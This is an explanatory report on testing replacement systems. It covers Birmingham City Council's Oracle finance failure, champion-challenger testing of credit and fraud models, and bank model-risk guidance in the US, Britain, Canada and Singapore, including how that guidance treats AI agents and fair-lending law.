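Birmingham City Council, one of the largest local authorities in Europe, changed its finance system in April 2022 and afterwards could not reliably match its ledger to its bank account. It had used SAP software since 1999 and had customised it over the years to suit its own procedures. The replacement was Oracle Fusion, a cloud package for accounts, payroll and personnel. Computer Weekly's *Auditor*, an account of the external auditor's 2025 report, reports that the council had planned to adopt Oracle's standard processes but ended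 up adapting the software to its existing ones. Adapting new software to old processes is another way of treating the old system as the standard.

One of the custom-built parts, the tool that matched the council's books with its bank statements, did not work. According to Novaknown's *Birmingham's £128m Oracle Failure Lands on Residents, Not Suppliers* (2026), Mark Stocks of Grant Thornton, the council's external auditor, told councillors that nobody had tested four core parts of the system before launch: the main ledger, the bills the council pays, the money it is owed, and bank reconciliation. With the ledger and bank reconciliation untested, the council had no sound basis for believing the new system's figures.

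A full parallel run would probably have exposed the fault at the first month-end, when staff tried to match both ledgers to the same bank statement. The council might also have found it much more cheaply by replaying an old month's bank statement and ledger entries through the new tool and counting how many payments it matched.

Missing information was only part of the problem. Grant Thornton's 2023 recommendations to the council, *Birmingham City Council External Audit 2020-21 to 2023-24*, record that the project was rated "red" before launch. According to Computing's *Catastrophic Birmingham City Council Oracle Fusion deployment went live*, the auditor's later report found that the council went live with known risks it had not adequately reduced. Better tests would have made those risks harder to dismiss but could not have forced a delay.

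An insider quoted in Computer Weekly's *How poor IT project management failed Birmingham Oracle implementation* said the council had "no cash collection, no bank reconciliation" after launch. Novaknown reports that the council wrongly allocated about £2 billion of transactions and that researchers counted more than 70,000 transaction errors. If each error took 15 minutes to correct, 70,000 would take 17,500 hours, or about ten years for one person. The council brought in consultants and temporary staff to clear the backlog, and it struggled to collect unpaid council tax and business rates, according to the Audit Reform Lab, a research group at the University of Sheffield.

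The faults also damaged the evidence auditors needed. When the new system launched, some of the council's other systems had no working connection to it, so staff transferred figures through journals, entries made directly in the ledger. The council told Grant Thornton that it had controls to ensure the data arrived correctly. In autumn 2023 the auditors still could not verify this, and the council had not produced accounts for the financial year that ended in March.

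The council effectively went bankrupt that September. Grant Thornton described the Oracle failure as a contributing factor in the council's financial position, but not a fundamental one. The council also faced equal pay claims that officials estimated at up to £760 million.

The council eventually decided to install Oracle again, this time with explicit acceptance conditions. At one stage, testers had to achieve a 95% pass rate with no severe defects. They achieved 73.3% with ten severe defects, and the council postponed the launch, according to a Register report quoted in Slashdot's *Disastrous Oracle Implementation At Europe's Largest City Council*. The separate limit on severe defects matters because every test counts equally toward the pass rate. In a set of 400 tests, a 95% pass rate allows 20 failures, which could include every test of bank reconciliation.

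In October 2025 the government-appointed commissioners overseeing the council judged the rebuild to be on schedule. However, *Birmingham City Council Commissioners third report* (McArdle, Coughlan and colleagues, 2025) listed user testing and correcting poor-quality data among the remaining risks. By March 2026 councillors were again complaining about delays (Brock, 2026, *Councillor slams ‘lack of respect’ over delay*).

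The rebuilt system went live in August 2026. In November the programme director told the audit committee that it had no "showstopper" faults and that the two attempts had cost £128.1 million, compared with £19.965 million in the 2019 business case. In January the council had forecast a total of £144.4 million by 2027/28. It is too early to know whether the rebuilt system can produce reliable annual accounts, because its first year-end close will be in March 2027. The council signed its draft accounts for 2025/26 on 30 June 2026, before the system went live, according to Birmingham City Council's *Financial Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026).

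## Testing a challenger model in credit and fraud

Nobody can tell on the day of a credit decision whether it was right, so lenders test a challenger in stages and let it decide more real cases only as the evidence builds up.

### From past data to promotion

Taylor advises firms to agree before the test on what counts as success and over what period. A measure that gives quick answers may be the wrong one. *Query as Anchor* (2026) describes a two-week randomised test at the payments company Alipay, in which a new model chose when to call customers about borrowing. The rate at which customers drew on their credit rose by 12.5%, and the average balance by 5.3%. These gains may no longer look like a success after a year if the extra borrowers fail to repay.

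Once the firm has chosen its measure, a typical test has five stages.

| Stage | Who decides real cases? | What the firm can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past data | Nobody, since the cases are closed | Whether the challenger ranks past borrowers better | How people turned down in the past would have behaved |
| Silent scoring | The champion | Whether the challenger works on live data, and where the two disagree | Outcomes for people whom only the challenger would accept |
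| Small live split | The challenger, for perhaps 5% of customers | Outcomes of the challenger's own decisions | Rare cases and effects at full volume |
| Larger share | The challenger, for perhaps 20% to 50% | More precise results, and the effect on staff workloads | Outcomes for people whom both models reject |
| Promotion | The challenger, for nearly everyone | Whether the improvement lasts | Outcomes for people whom the new champion rejects |

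To test a challenger on past data, the firm trains it on older cases and tests it on newer ones. It leaves out the newest cases because some of their outcomes are not yet known. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk on fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, gives the example of a model built at the end of December. The team trains the model on payments from January to September and tests it on those from October, leaving out November and December because cardholders can take two months to notice and dispute a fraudulent payment.

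Past data tends to make a credit model look better than it is, because the lender knows the outcomes only for people it accepted. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) simulated a lender that judged its model on such data. The lender would have expected about 1.4% of its new loans to go bad, but when it used the model to choose from the full range of applicants, about 21% did. The simulated applicants were unusually risky, so most lenders would see a smaller gap.

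Silent scoring shows whether the challenger works on live data. For example, a credit bureau may have changed the format of a field, or the model may take three seconds to respond when the checkout page allows a fraction of a second.

Taylor recommends running the whole set-up with the champion's strategy in every group before using the challenger for any decisions. If the system then approves 60% of applicants in one large group and 55% in another, something is wrong with the assignment or the records.

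The live split comes next, and the firm raises the challenger's share if the results are good. But changing the share can distort the comparison. Suppose a company handles a million payments a month, and two fraud models perform identically. Fraud causes losses on 0.1% of payments in November and 0.2% in December, when criminals are busier. The challenger handles 10% of payments in November and 50% in December. Over the two months, its fraud rate is 0.18% and the champion's is 0.14%, only because a larger share of the challenger's payments came in December. Comparing the models within each month avoids this distortion.

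It helps if the rule for promoting a challenger covers more than the main measure. *JourneyFormer* (2026), on a model that ranks search results at Airbnb, reports that a new model can launch only if it significantly improves a key business measure without breaching limits on others. A lender might require higher profit with no rise in complaints. Banks also have to satisfy their regulators before they replace a model. After promoting the challenger, the firm can keep a small random share of customers on the old champion for a while to see whether the improvement lasts.

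### Assigning customers and changing one thing at a time

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. It works best if the firm assigns customers rather than individual applications or transactions. If the firm assigned each application at random, someone the champion rejected on Monday could reapply on Tuesday and get the challenger. Persistent applicants would then have a chance with both models, and the test would no longer show what happens under either one alone.

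The problem is worse for existing accounts. If the challenger raises a customer's credit limit in March, the champion lowers it in May, and the customer defaults in August, the lender can't attribute the default to either model.

Airbnb keeps each guest with one model by using a hash, a formula that turns the guest's ID number into another number that looks random but is always the same for that ID. A lender could use a formula that gives results from 0 to 99 and send customers with results from 0 to 4, about 5% of them, to the challenger for the whole test. The lender should change the formula for its next test so that it doesn't always experiment on the same people.

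FICO defines a challenger as the current strategy with one change. Suppose a lender installs a new model and at the same time cuts its approval rate from 60% to 50%. Defaults will probably fall even if the new model is no better, because the lender has stopped accepting its riskiest customers. To test the model alone, the lender needs to use the same approval rate for the old and new models.

A lender can still test two ideas together if it uses enough groups. To try a new model and a new reminder letter, it needs four: neither change, only the model, only the letter, and both. This also shows whether the letter works better with one model than with the other, but each combination gets fewer customers. FICO recommends planning challengers systematically like this, because picking the best of a few arbitrary ones may lead a firm away from the best strategy.

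### Applicants on whom the models disagree

Suppose a lender silently scores 10,000 applications with a challenger. Each model would approve 6,000, but not the same 6,000.

| | Challenger approves | Challenger rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Champion approves | 5,200 | 800 |
| Champion rejects | 800 | 3,200 |

Both models would approve 5,200 of the applicants and reject 3,200, so one can outperform the other only on the 1,600 on whom they disagree.

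A year later, 72 (9%) of the 800 people whom only the champion approved have defaulted. Assuming the loans are of similar size and price, the challenger is better only if fewer than 72 of the 800 people whom only it approved would have defaulted. The lender doesn't know how many would have, because it never lent to them.

These results do not show that the challenger is the better model. Suppose that only 3% of the 5,200 defaulted. The 9% default rate among the champion's extra 800 then shows that the challenger was right to consider them riskier than most, and its supporters may present this as a win. But people near the cut-off usually are riskier, and the 800 whom the challenger would have accepted instead may be too. The 9% does not show how many of them would have defaulted.

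Silent scoring can be enough to compare the two models if the challenger is only stricter than the champion. If the challenger would reject 800 customers the champion accepted and accept nobody new, the lender already has every outcome it needs.

Lenders call the two groups swap-ins (newly accepted) and swap-outs (newly rejected). *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) compares them using past loans whose outcomes were all known. The challenger was a version of a credit model that also accounted for economic conditions. When each model approved 80% of the loans, 3.3% to 4.4% of the swap-ins defaulted, compared with 5.5% to 7.2% of the swap-outs. The challenger avoided 9 to 21 defaults per 10,000 approved loans. At a 95% approval rate, the two groups were much more similar, and the result ranged from two more defaults to five fewer. A better model may therefore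 help little when a lender accepts almost everyone.

A live split produces some of the missing outcomes, but slowly. If the challenger decides 5% of the 10,000 applications, it will lend to only about 40 people whom the champion would have rejected. To learn more from so few loans, the lender can have both models score every application, whichever one decides. It can then leave out the loans that both models would have made, and compare those 40 people with the roughly 760 in the other group whom the champion approved but the challenger would have rejected.

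### Estimating the missing outcomes

Reject inference means estimating whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The crudest method is to count them all as defaulters. Another is to assign each the outcome the current model predicts, and a more cautious one is to assume that rejected applicants default somewhat more often than accepted applicants with the same score.

Kozodoi and colleagues could check such methods because Monedo, a company making small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random. They used each method to build a model, then measured the share of bad loans among the 20% to 40% of applicants the model rated safest. When the model ignored rejected applicants, 23.9% of the loans were bad. Treating all rejected applicants as defaulters raised this to 31.4%. The best method, which the researchers designed themselves, assigned outcomes only to carefully selected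 rejected applicants and lowered the share to 22.1%, a real but small improvement for so much work.

Reject inference was more useful for predicting how a finished model would perform. The researchers gave each rejected applicant a random outcome based on an existing score, so that someone with a 30% risk defaulted in 30% of the simulations. They then averaged the results. The method cut the typical error in the predicted bad rate from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3.

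In a champion-challenger test, though, the existing score usually comes from the champion. Suppose the champion puts the average default risk of the challenger's 800 at 12%. The simulation will then produce about 96 defaults, more than the champion's 72, and the challenger will lose. The simulation can't test whether the champion has misjudged these people, which is the point in dispute, because it treats the champion's estimates as correct.

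Statistics can't fully solve this problem. A German bank accepted 4,000 of 9,780 loan applicants, and 169 of those accepted defaulted. In 2013, a researcher helped apply reject inference to this data. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026), by the same researcher, concludes that the data can't identify what the method is meant to correct. Different assumptions about the 5,780 rejected applicants can fit the known outcomes equally well.

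The gap can be very wide. In 2012 the American online lender LendingClub made no loans to people with credit scores below 660. *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 180,903 applications from people below that score in a set of 390,644, or 46%. Any estimate of how those applicants would have repaid extrapolates from borrowers with better scores.

### Buying credit data and lending at random

A lender can also buy credit-bureau data to see how rejected applicants repaid loans from other companies. This data shows real behaviour, but only for applicants who found another lender. Suppose 500 of the challenger's 800 did, and 40 of them defaulted. At that 8% rate, all 800 would produce 64 defaults, so the challenger appears to do better than the champion, which had 72. But every lender may have refused the other 300 for good reason. If 15% of them would have defaulted, the total is 85, and the challenger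 does worse than the champion. The loans from other companies may also have been smaller or cheaper than the lender's own, or secured on a car.

Some lenders use a bureau's credit score to guess whether rejected applicants would have repaid, but a score is weaker evidence than actual repayments. In the Monedo data, this method produced 25.1% bad loans, which was worse than ignoring rejected applicants.

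The most reliable remedy, though an expensive one, is to lend to a small random share of the people whom the lender would normally reject. Of Monedo's 1,967 random loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of those it approved normally, so the experiment produced roughly 530 more bad loans than the same number of ordinary ones. Defaults also damage the borrowers' credit records. A lender can limit the harm by choosing at random only from people who narrowly missed the cut-off or on whom the models disagree. It could also offer smaller loans, but someone who repays £500 might not have repaid £5,000.

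### Software against human underwriters

The same design works when the champion is a team of people. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a large American car-loan company that introduced automated underwriting in 2013. The company randomly sent half of its applications to the software and half to its human underwriters. About two million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to 140,000 loans.

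The software's loans earned 10.2% more profit than the human underwriters' loans and defaulted 6.8% less often. In a 2021 presentation of the study, Jansen and colleagues reported profit margins of 29.1% for the software and 26.4% for the underwriters, and a difference in default rates of 1.6 percentage points. The two groups of loans did about equally well when they were simple and low-risk, and the software's advantage came mainly from complicated and risky loans. The gap was especially wide just below a limit on how much customers could borrow relative to the car's value. Above the limit, high-risk customers needed an exception and had to pay more interest. Human underwriters approved many risky loans just below the limit, and after three years the software's loans in that range had a default rate eight percentage points lower.

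This is strong evidence because of the random assignment and the number of loans. But the software also set interest rates about 0.44 percentage points higher, so the test compared two complete ways of lending, not just two judgements of risk. Higher rates can also drive customers away, so a lender deciding whether to switch would want to know the profit per application as well as per loan.

The result may not hold in different conditions either. Khoei, who also studied car loans, found that automated underwriting got substantially worse relative to human underwriters during the pandemic, particularly for riskier borrowers. The study did not assign loans at random, so it is weaker evidence of cause. But the finding is plausible, because software trained on earlier years' data had no examples of so many people losing their income at once.

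### When a blocked payment hides its outcome

When a fraud model blocks a payment, the bank loses the evidence of whether the model was right. If a fraudulent payment goes through, the cardholder will probably dispute it, and the bank will take the money back from the shop, which is called a chargeback. If the model blocks the payment, there is nothing to dispute. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) points out that although approving a payment shows what blocking it would have achieved, blocking it doesn't show what would have happened if it had been approved.

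Even a low rate of wrongly blocked payments matters because fraud is rare. According to Stripe's *How we built it*, about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the company's system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. A million payments would therefore include about 1,000 frauds and 1,000 wrongly blocked payments. Even if the system caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate.

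To measure such mistakes, a company can let through a random sample of the payments it would normally block. Suppose a model marks 4,000 payments for blocking and the company lets through 5%, or 200. If 50 of the 200 prove legitimate after enough time for disputes, then about a quarter of the 4,000, or 1,000, were probably legitimate. With a sample of this size, the true number could reasonably be from about 760 to 1,240.

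The same sample shows how much fraud the model catches. If a quarter of the 4,000 payments were legitimate, about 3,000 were fraudulent. If another 500 fraudulent payments scored too low for the model to block, it caught 86% of the 3,500 fraudulent payments.

Manapat describes this method at Stripe, along with a version that lets through less fraud. The company learns little from letting through a payment that is almost certainly fraudulent, so it lets through more of the doubtful payments and very few of the obvious frauds. It then weights each payment it let through by one divided by that payment's chance of getting through. Suppose 2,000 of the 4,000 payments are doubtful, and the company lets through 9% of them, or 180, and 1% of the other 2,000, or 20. If 81 of the doubtful payments and one of the others prove legitimate, the estimated number of legitimate payments is 81 ÷ 0.09 plus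 1 ÷ 0.01, which is again 1,000, but the company has let through 118 frauds instead of 150.

But one payment can greatly change the estimate. If two of the 20 obvious payments had been legitimate instead of one, the estimate would have been 100 higher. At Stripe, some payments had a one-in-10,000 chance of getting through, so each one that did had a weight of 10,000. The company's running measures of accuracy covered 90 days and jumped whenever such a payment entered or left that period.

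Unlike a live split, this method lets the company use one sample to test any number of challengers. The company already has the outcomes and weights, so it only has to calculate which of the sampled payments each new model would have blocked.

Letting fraud through on purpose is expensive. *Virtual Control Group* (Tocker, 2022) proposes an alternative, developed at Meta, that estimates statistically how many blocked payments were fraudulent without releasing any. Tocker reports acceptable errors in several uses. However, a company can't confirm that the estimate works for its own payments unless it releases or investigates some of the blocked ones. Staff can review them by hand, but Tocker warns that this is laborious and gives unreliable answers.

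Insurers have the opposite problem. Nobody disputes a fraudulent claim after the insurer pays it, so insurers find fraud only in the claims they investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers who investigate only suspicious claims can learn the wrong signs of fraud, and recommends also investigating some claims for what they might reveal.

### Late chargebacks and fraudsters who adapt

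Chargebacks arrive over several months. In *TRIDENT-Seq*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give figures for payments made through the payments company Ant International in April and May 2026. Of the chargebacks recorded by late October, 64% had arrived within 30 days of the payment, 85% within 60 days and 99.4% within 120 days. A company that judged a new model after one month would miss about a third of the chargebacks. If it compared the new model's first month with the champion's results from the previous spring, the new model would look much better than it was. Comparing the two models on payments from the same dates largely avoids this problem, unless one model is better at catching the kinds of fraud that people report late.

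Fraudsters also react to the models. Han and colleagues describe one who tried a new card after a rejection, then a new card and a new device after a second rejection. The third attempt succeeded two minutes after the first.

Persistence like this can bias a random sample. If each attempt that would normally be blocked has a 5% chance of being let through, someone who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. The sample will then contain too many persistent fraudsters and too few ordinary customers who gave up after one rejection. Manapat solves this by treating the whole payment session as one case and letting through either every attempt in it or none.

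Retries can also distort a live split. If the challenger blocks a fraudster whose next attempt goes to the champion, the fraud may succeed there and count against the champion. The challenger then appears to have prevented the fraud, when it only diverted it to the champion. Assigning each customer to one model helps, but a fraudster with a new card and device may look like a new customer.

A challenger may also have a temporary advantage, because fraudsters have had months to learn how to get past the champion. They have little reason to study the challenger while it handles only 5% of payments. Once it is promoted, they have a reason to study it, and its results may get worse.

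A model can also get worse because of gaps in its training data. In Manapat's account, a fraud model retrained after a year did much worse in tests than the original. The original had been blocking fraud all year, so the blocked payments had no outcomes for the new model to learn from. Manapat rejected changes in fraudsters' methods as the explanation for such a large drop.

### Ant International's test of three fraud models

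In 2026, Ant International tested a new fraud model against its existing one and a third design. For its service to small and medium-sized merchants, it ran silent scoring separately from the live split. From 8 June to 2 August, all three models scored payments but blocked none. In ordinary silent scoring, the champion keeps blocking payments, so the company can't see whether those payments were fraudulent. Blocking nothing made the comparison fair, but it also let through fraud that the models could have stopped.

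Han and colleagues measured what share of fraudulent payments fell within the 0.5% of payments that each model scored as riskiest. The share was 29.8% for the new model, 16.5% for the third design and 7.4% for the existing model. If the company had blocked those payments, it would have missed 70.2% of the fraud with the new model and 92.6% with the existing one, so switching should cut missed fraud by about 24%.

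The live split tested this from 3 August to 14 October. Each model made real decisions for a random share of payments and could intervene in 0.5% of them. The new model's chargeback rate, measured in money, was 28% lower than the existing model's, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 42%. The silent-stage result was based on the number of payments instead of money, but the two results are close enough to support each other.

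Across all the businesses in the test, which covered about 28 million payments, chargebacks were 37.7% lower with the new model. That figure may be distorted because it combines all dates, and the models' shares of traffic shifted for a time. For the small-merchant service, the researchers also calculated the reduction after giving each date the same weight in every group, and it fell only slightly, from 28% to 26%.

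The researchers also measured the results early. They counted chargebacks recorded by 25 October, when the small-merchant payments in the live stage had between 11 and 83 days of follow-up, all short of 120. The paper describes assigning transactions, not customers, to the models. If a blocked fraudster's next attempt was randomly assigned again among three equal groups, it had a two-in-three chance of going to a different model, so some of the measured improvement may be fraud that moved from one group to another.

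## What bank regulators expect before a model is replaced

A challenger that wins its test still needs approval from people who didn't build it. At American banks, this expectation comes from the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Their general guidance on models covers who should check a model, when, and against what evidence.

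### What the 2011 guidance asked for

From 2011 to 2026, the main regulatory text was the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who can find a model's weaknesses and get the bank to act on them.

Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on the launch date has little incentive to find faults. An auditor who can't follow the mathematics will miss them, and a bank can easily ignore a junior analyst whose objections nobody has to answer. The people who rated Birmingham's Oracle project "red" before launch saw the danger but lacked the influence to stop the launch.

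The regulators doubted that a model's users could challenge it enough on their own, because users are less likely to question results that benefit them. A sales manager who earns commission on each loan will complain about a challenger that approves too few applicants, but probably not about one that approves too many.

Validation is the formal version of this challenge. The regulators wanted it done by people who had not developed the model, would not use it and had no stake in the result. Developers could run some of the tests if an independent party reviewed the work critically and made further checks. The regulators also expected banks to validate material changes as well as new models, and to review every model at least once a year.

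If validation found significant deficiencies, the bank was supposed to keep the model out of use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until it had resolved them. If the bank couldn't finish validation in time, for instance because a new type of loan had no repayment history, it was supposed to tell users and senior managers and limit the risk in other ways.

SR 11-7 also called for benchmarking, comparing a model's inputs and outputs with those from other data or models, such as a credit bureau's. A difference should lead to an investigation, but it doesn't prove the model wrong, because the benchmark is only another estimate. Agreement counts in the model's favour, although the regulators warned that it can give false comfort. Two credit models trained on the same boom years could agree almost perfectly and both underestimate defaults in a recession.

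The passage closest to champion-challenger testing concerned "parallel outcomes analysis". When a bank adjusts a model, it should compare the forecasts of both the original and the adjusted version with what actually happened. If the adjusted version doesn't do better, it probably needs more changes, or even a complete redesign, before it replaces the original. Despite its name, this analysis differs from a parallel run because it tests how accurate the two versions are rather than whether they agree. Both versions can make forecasts for the same loans, so the bank doesn't need to split live cases between them.

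Suppose a bank made 20,000 loans and 860 of the borrowers defaulted. The original model had forecast 1,000 defaults and the adjusted model 840, so the adjusted model was much closer on the total. But the original model was closer for both homeowners and renters. It had forecast 300 defaults among homeowners and 700 among renters, while the adjusted model had forecast 420 for each group. The actual numbers were 260 and 600. The adjusted model's overestimate for homeowners had nearly cancelled its underestimate for renters, as can happen with errors in payroll totals.

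SR 11-7 recommended a range of tests because every test has weaknesses. For models that forecast years ahead, it recommended early-warning measures soon after launch as well as the full comparison with outcomes.

### The guidance that replaced it in April 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The OCC and the FDIC issued the same text. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also apply to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

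SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism simply for failing to comply with it. But a footnote says regulators may still act against violations of the law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. A bank that used an unchecked fraud model to decide every payment could therefore still face regulatory action.

The new definition of a model in SR 26-2 covers complex quantitative methods based on statistical, economic or financial theories. It excludes simple arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules. The definition includes a model that predicts loan defaults, but not payroll software or most of a core-banking ledger. A bank that compares two ledgers in a parallel run is therefore mostly testing software that SR 26-2 doesn't cover.

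Regulators still expect effective challenge by people with expertise, independence and enough standing to get changes made. Validation generally comes before a model's first use. If an urgent business need prevents this, the bank should pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people concerned, and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

A challenger in a live split makes real decisions, so the sensible reading is that validation should come before the split, not at promotion. Silent scoring before the split can give the validators evidence. If a model is needed urgently, a small live split could also be one of the limits on its use. For example, a bank facing a new type of fraud might let a partly validated model decide 5% of payments while the validators finish their work.

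SR 26-2 describes outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with real-world results. It also suggests benchmarking against other models as a practical check where evaluating the theory behind a model would be less useful. It does not mention champion-challenger testing or parallel running. The four-quarter parallel run for banks' own capital models comes from separate capital rules.

SR 26-2 drops several of the firmer instructions in SR 11-7. It no longer tells banks to test the original and adjusted models against outcomes before one replaces the other. It no longer sets a minimum of one review a year, and the timing of validation depends partly on how often and how much a model changes. It drops the instruction to withhold or tightly restrict a model with significant deficiencies. Large banks will probably keep many of these practices, since they had 15 years to build them into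 their own policies. But with fewer regulatory instructions to cite, a validator who wants to delay a launch now has to rely more on the bank's own rules.

### AI agents and the missing guidance

Footnote 3 of SR 26-2 excludes generative AI (systems that produce content such as text or images) and agentic AI, on the grounds that both are new and changing rapidly. The guidance still covers other AI models, such as a machine-learning model that scores loan applicants. For tools outside the guidance, a bank should use its own risk-management and governance practices to determine the controls. The bank is therefore still responsible for its agents, but the guidance doesn't specify how to test them.

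The boundary may fall within a single process. Suppose an agent reads an applicant's payslips, calculates their income and passes it to a credit model. The guidance covers the credit model but apparently not the agent, although misreading a payslip could distort the score as badly as a fault in the model. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complained that bankers had to sort out many concerns about agents for themselves.

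In April the OCC (2026) said that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future". The request would cover model risk management generally and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic systems. In June, Quartz (2026) still described the request as a plan. It also quoted Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, as saying in May that banks were relying on existing risk-management frameworks for AI.

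The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), dated 4 November, is guidance for its own examiners. The title is the US government's new term for AI. The guidance applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase, however simple the technology. A basic rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

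The OCC's framework sets no requirements or supervisory expectations for banks, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). But it indicates that examiners may ask whether a bank assessed an agent before deployment and again after a material change, and whether it monitors rare but harmful events as well as average performance. They may also ask how the bank has adapted its model-risk practices to systems that can give different answers to the same question.

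Reassessing an agent after a change is especially important when a bank buys the agent from a vendor. If the vendor replaces the underlying language model, the bank's earlier test results apply to a system it no longer uses.

State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks, many of them far smaller than the ones federal regulators had in mind for SR 26-2. In September, their umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners looking at AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Later that month, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) described state attorneys general as wanting Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had left agentic AI out of their guidance that year.

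### Britain, Canada and Singapore

Regulators in Britain, Canada and Singapore have drawn the boundary differently.

| Country | Document and dates | Model changes | Testing before use | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | SR 26-2, issued April 2026 | Their scope and frequency affect when to validate | Validation generally comes first, with extra controls if it can't | Excluded |
| Britain | SS1/23, in effect since May 2024 | Material changes need independent validation | Validation comes first, with temporary exceptions | Not named, but the definition may cover them |
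| Canada | Guideline E-23, due to take effect in May 2027 | Modified models need review | Review comes before deployment, in proportion to risk | AI named, and agents probably covered |
| Singapore | Guidelines proposed in November 2025 | Firms need controls over changes | Evaluation and testing come before deployment | Named and covered |

The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, published SS1/23 in May 2023 for banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. SS1/23 defines a model more broadly than the American definition does, because the output can be qualitative as well as quantitative. An agent that reads customers' complaints and classifies some as serious could therefore count as a model under the British definition but not the American one. This is an inference from the definition, because SS1/23 predates the use of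 such agents in banks.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of its model risk guideline, E-23, in September 2025. It will apply from 1 May 2027 to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers. Until then, the 2017 version remains in force and covers only deposit-taking institutions such as banks. The new definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods that process data to generate results. An agent that approves or rejects a transaction seems to fit that definition.

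Singapore's proposal is the clearest about AI agents, which it covers along with generative AI. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, opened a consultation on AI guidelines for all financial institutions on 13 November 2025 and took comments until 31 January 2026. Firms would assess each use of AI by its possible impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it, and apply stronger controls where the risks are greater. They would have 12 months to comply after the authority issued the final guidelines.

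A bank that operates in several of these countries may find it simplest to assess every agent before use and after each material change. The American exclusion wouldn't prevent this, and the bank would avoid arguing in each country about whether an agent counts as a model.

### Random assignment and fair-lending law

In a live split, two people with identical finances can apply for a loan on the same day and get different answers. American fair-lending law doesn't forbid this in itself. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds, and the Fair Housing Act adds disability and family status for home loans. Random assignment doesn't depend on any of these characteristics.

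The lender should be able to prove that the assignment was random, because a rejected applicant may suspect that it wasn't. It can do this by keeping the assignment formula and recording which model decided each case. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, already requires lenders to keep records of consumer credit applications for 25 months.

Random assignment doesn't protect a lender if the challenger discriminates. Suppose the champion approves 60% of men and 60% of women, while the challenger approves 62% of men and 50% of women. The lender sends the challenger 5% of 100,000 applicants, half of them women. The challenger will approve 1,250 of those 2,500 women, 250 fewer than the champion would have. Sending the challenger only 5% of applicants limits the harm, but it would not excuse unlawful discrimination.

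Silent scoring can reveal such a gap before the challenger rejects anyone, because the lender can compare approval rates without waiting for defaults. Outside mortgage lending, Regulation B generally stops lenders from asking applicants about their race or sex, so a lender may have to estimate these from names and addresses.

Unequal approval rates may be unlawful even if nobody intended to discriminate. Under the theory of disparate impact, a neutral rule can break the law if it excludes a disproportionate share of a protected group without a good business reason, or if a less discriminatory rule would serve the same purpose. If a champion-challenger test shows that the challenger earns as much with a smaller gap in approval rates, the lender may find it hard to justify keeping the champion.

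Federal regulators have retreated from this theory. The OCC stopped examining banks for disparate impact in July 2025, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing it from Regulation B. However, the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, and some states apply the theory under their own laws. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring, including an appendix on compliance, in April 2026. The withdrawal leaves banks with less official advice but doesn't change the statutes.

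Rejected applicants are also entitled to specific reasons, and lenders generally have 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of the decision. In a live split, the reasons must come from the model that made the decision. If the challenger rejected someone for a short employment history, a letter citing the champion's main reason, such as high debt, would be wrong. Lenders therefore need a working way to produce the challenger's reasons before it decides its first real case.

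Regulation B also sets conditions for credit-scoring systems that use age to predict repayment. They must be statistically sound and properly validated, and they can't count age against applicants who are 62 or older. A lender can't use the exception for urgent needs in SR 26-2 to avoid these conditions, because supervisory guidance doesn't override a regulation.

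## How long both should run

A test has to meet three conditions before it can end. Every kind of period and event must have occurred, the firm must have seen enough cases to put a limit on the error rate, and it must know how its decisions turned out.

Both systems should run long enough to cover infrequent events, collect enough cases and see the outcomes. Which of these takes longest depends on the work. An employer with 5,000 staff produces 5,000 payslips a month and can check them within days, but it may have to wait 11 months for the next annual pay rise. A firm that handles 200 supplier invoices a month needs 15 months to collect 3,000 of them. A lender that opens 10,000 accounts a month has plenty of cases but must wait a year to see who defaults. Since running two systems is expensive, it helps to work out all three waiting times before the test begins.

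### What two or three pay cycles miss

Payroll offices commonly test for two or three pay cycles. In *Your Guide to Payroll Parallel Testing*, published by the payroll company IRIS, Coward considers one cycle enough but expects more accurate data from two or three. Cycles are an awkward unit because they vary in length. Three monthly cycles always include the end of a quarter, but three weekly cycles may not include the end of a month.

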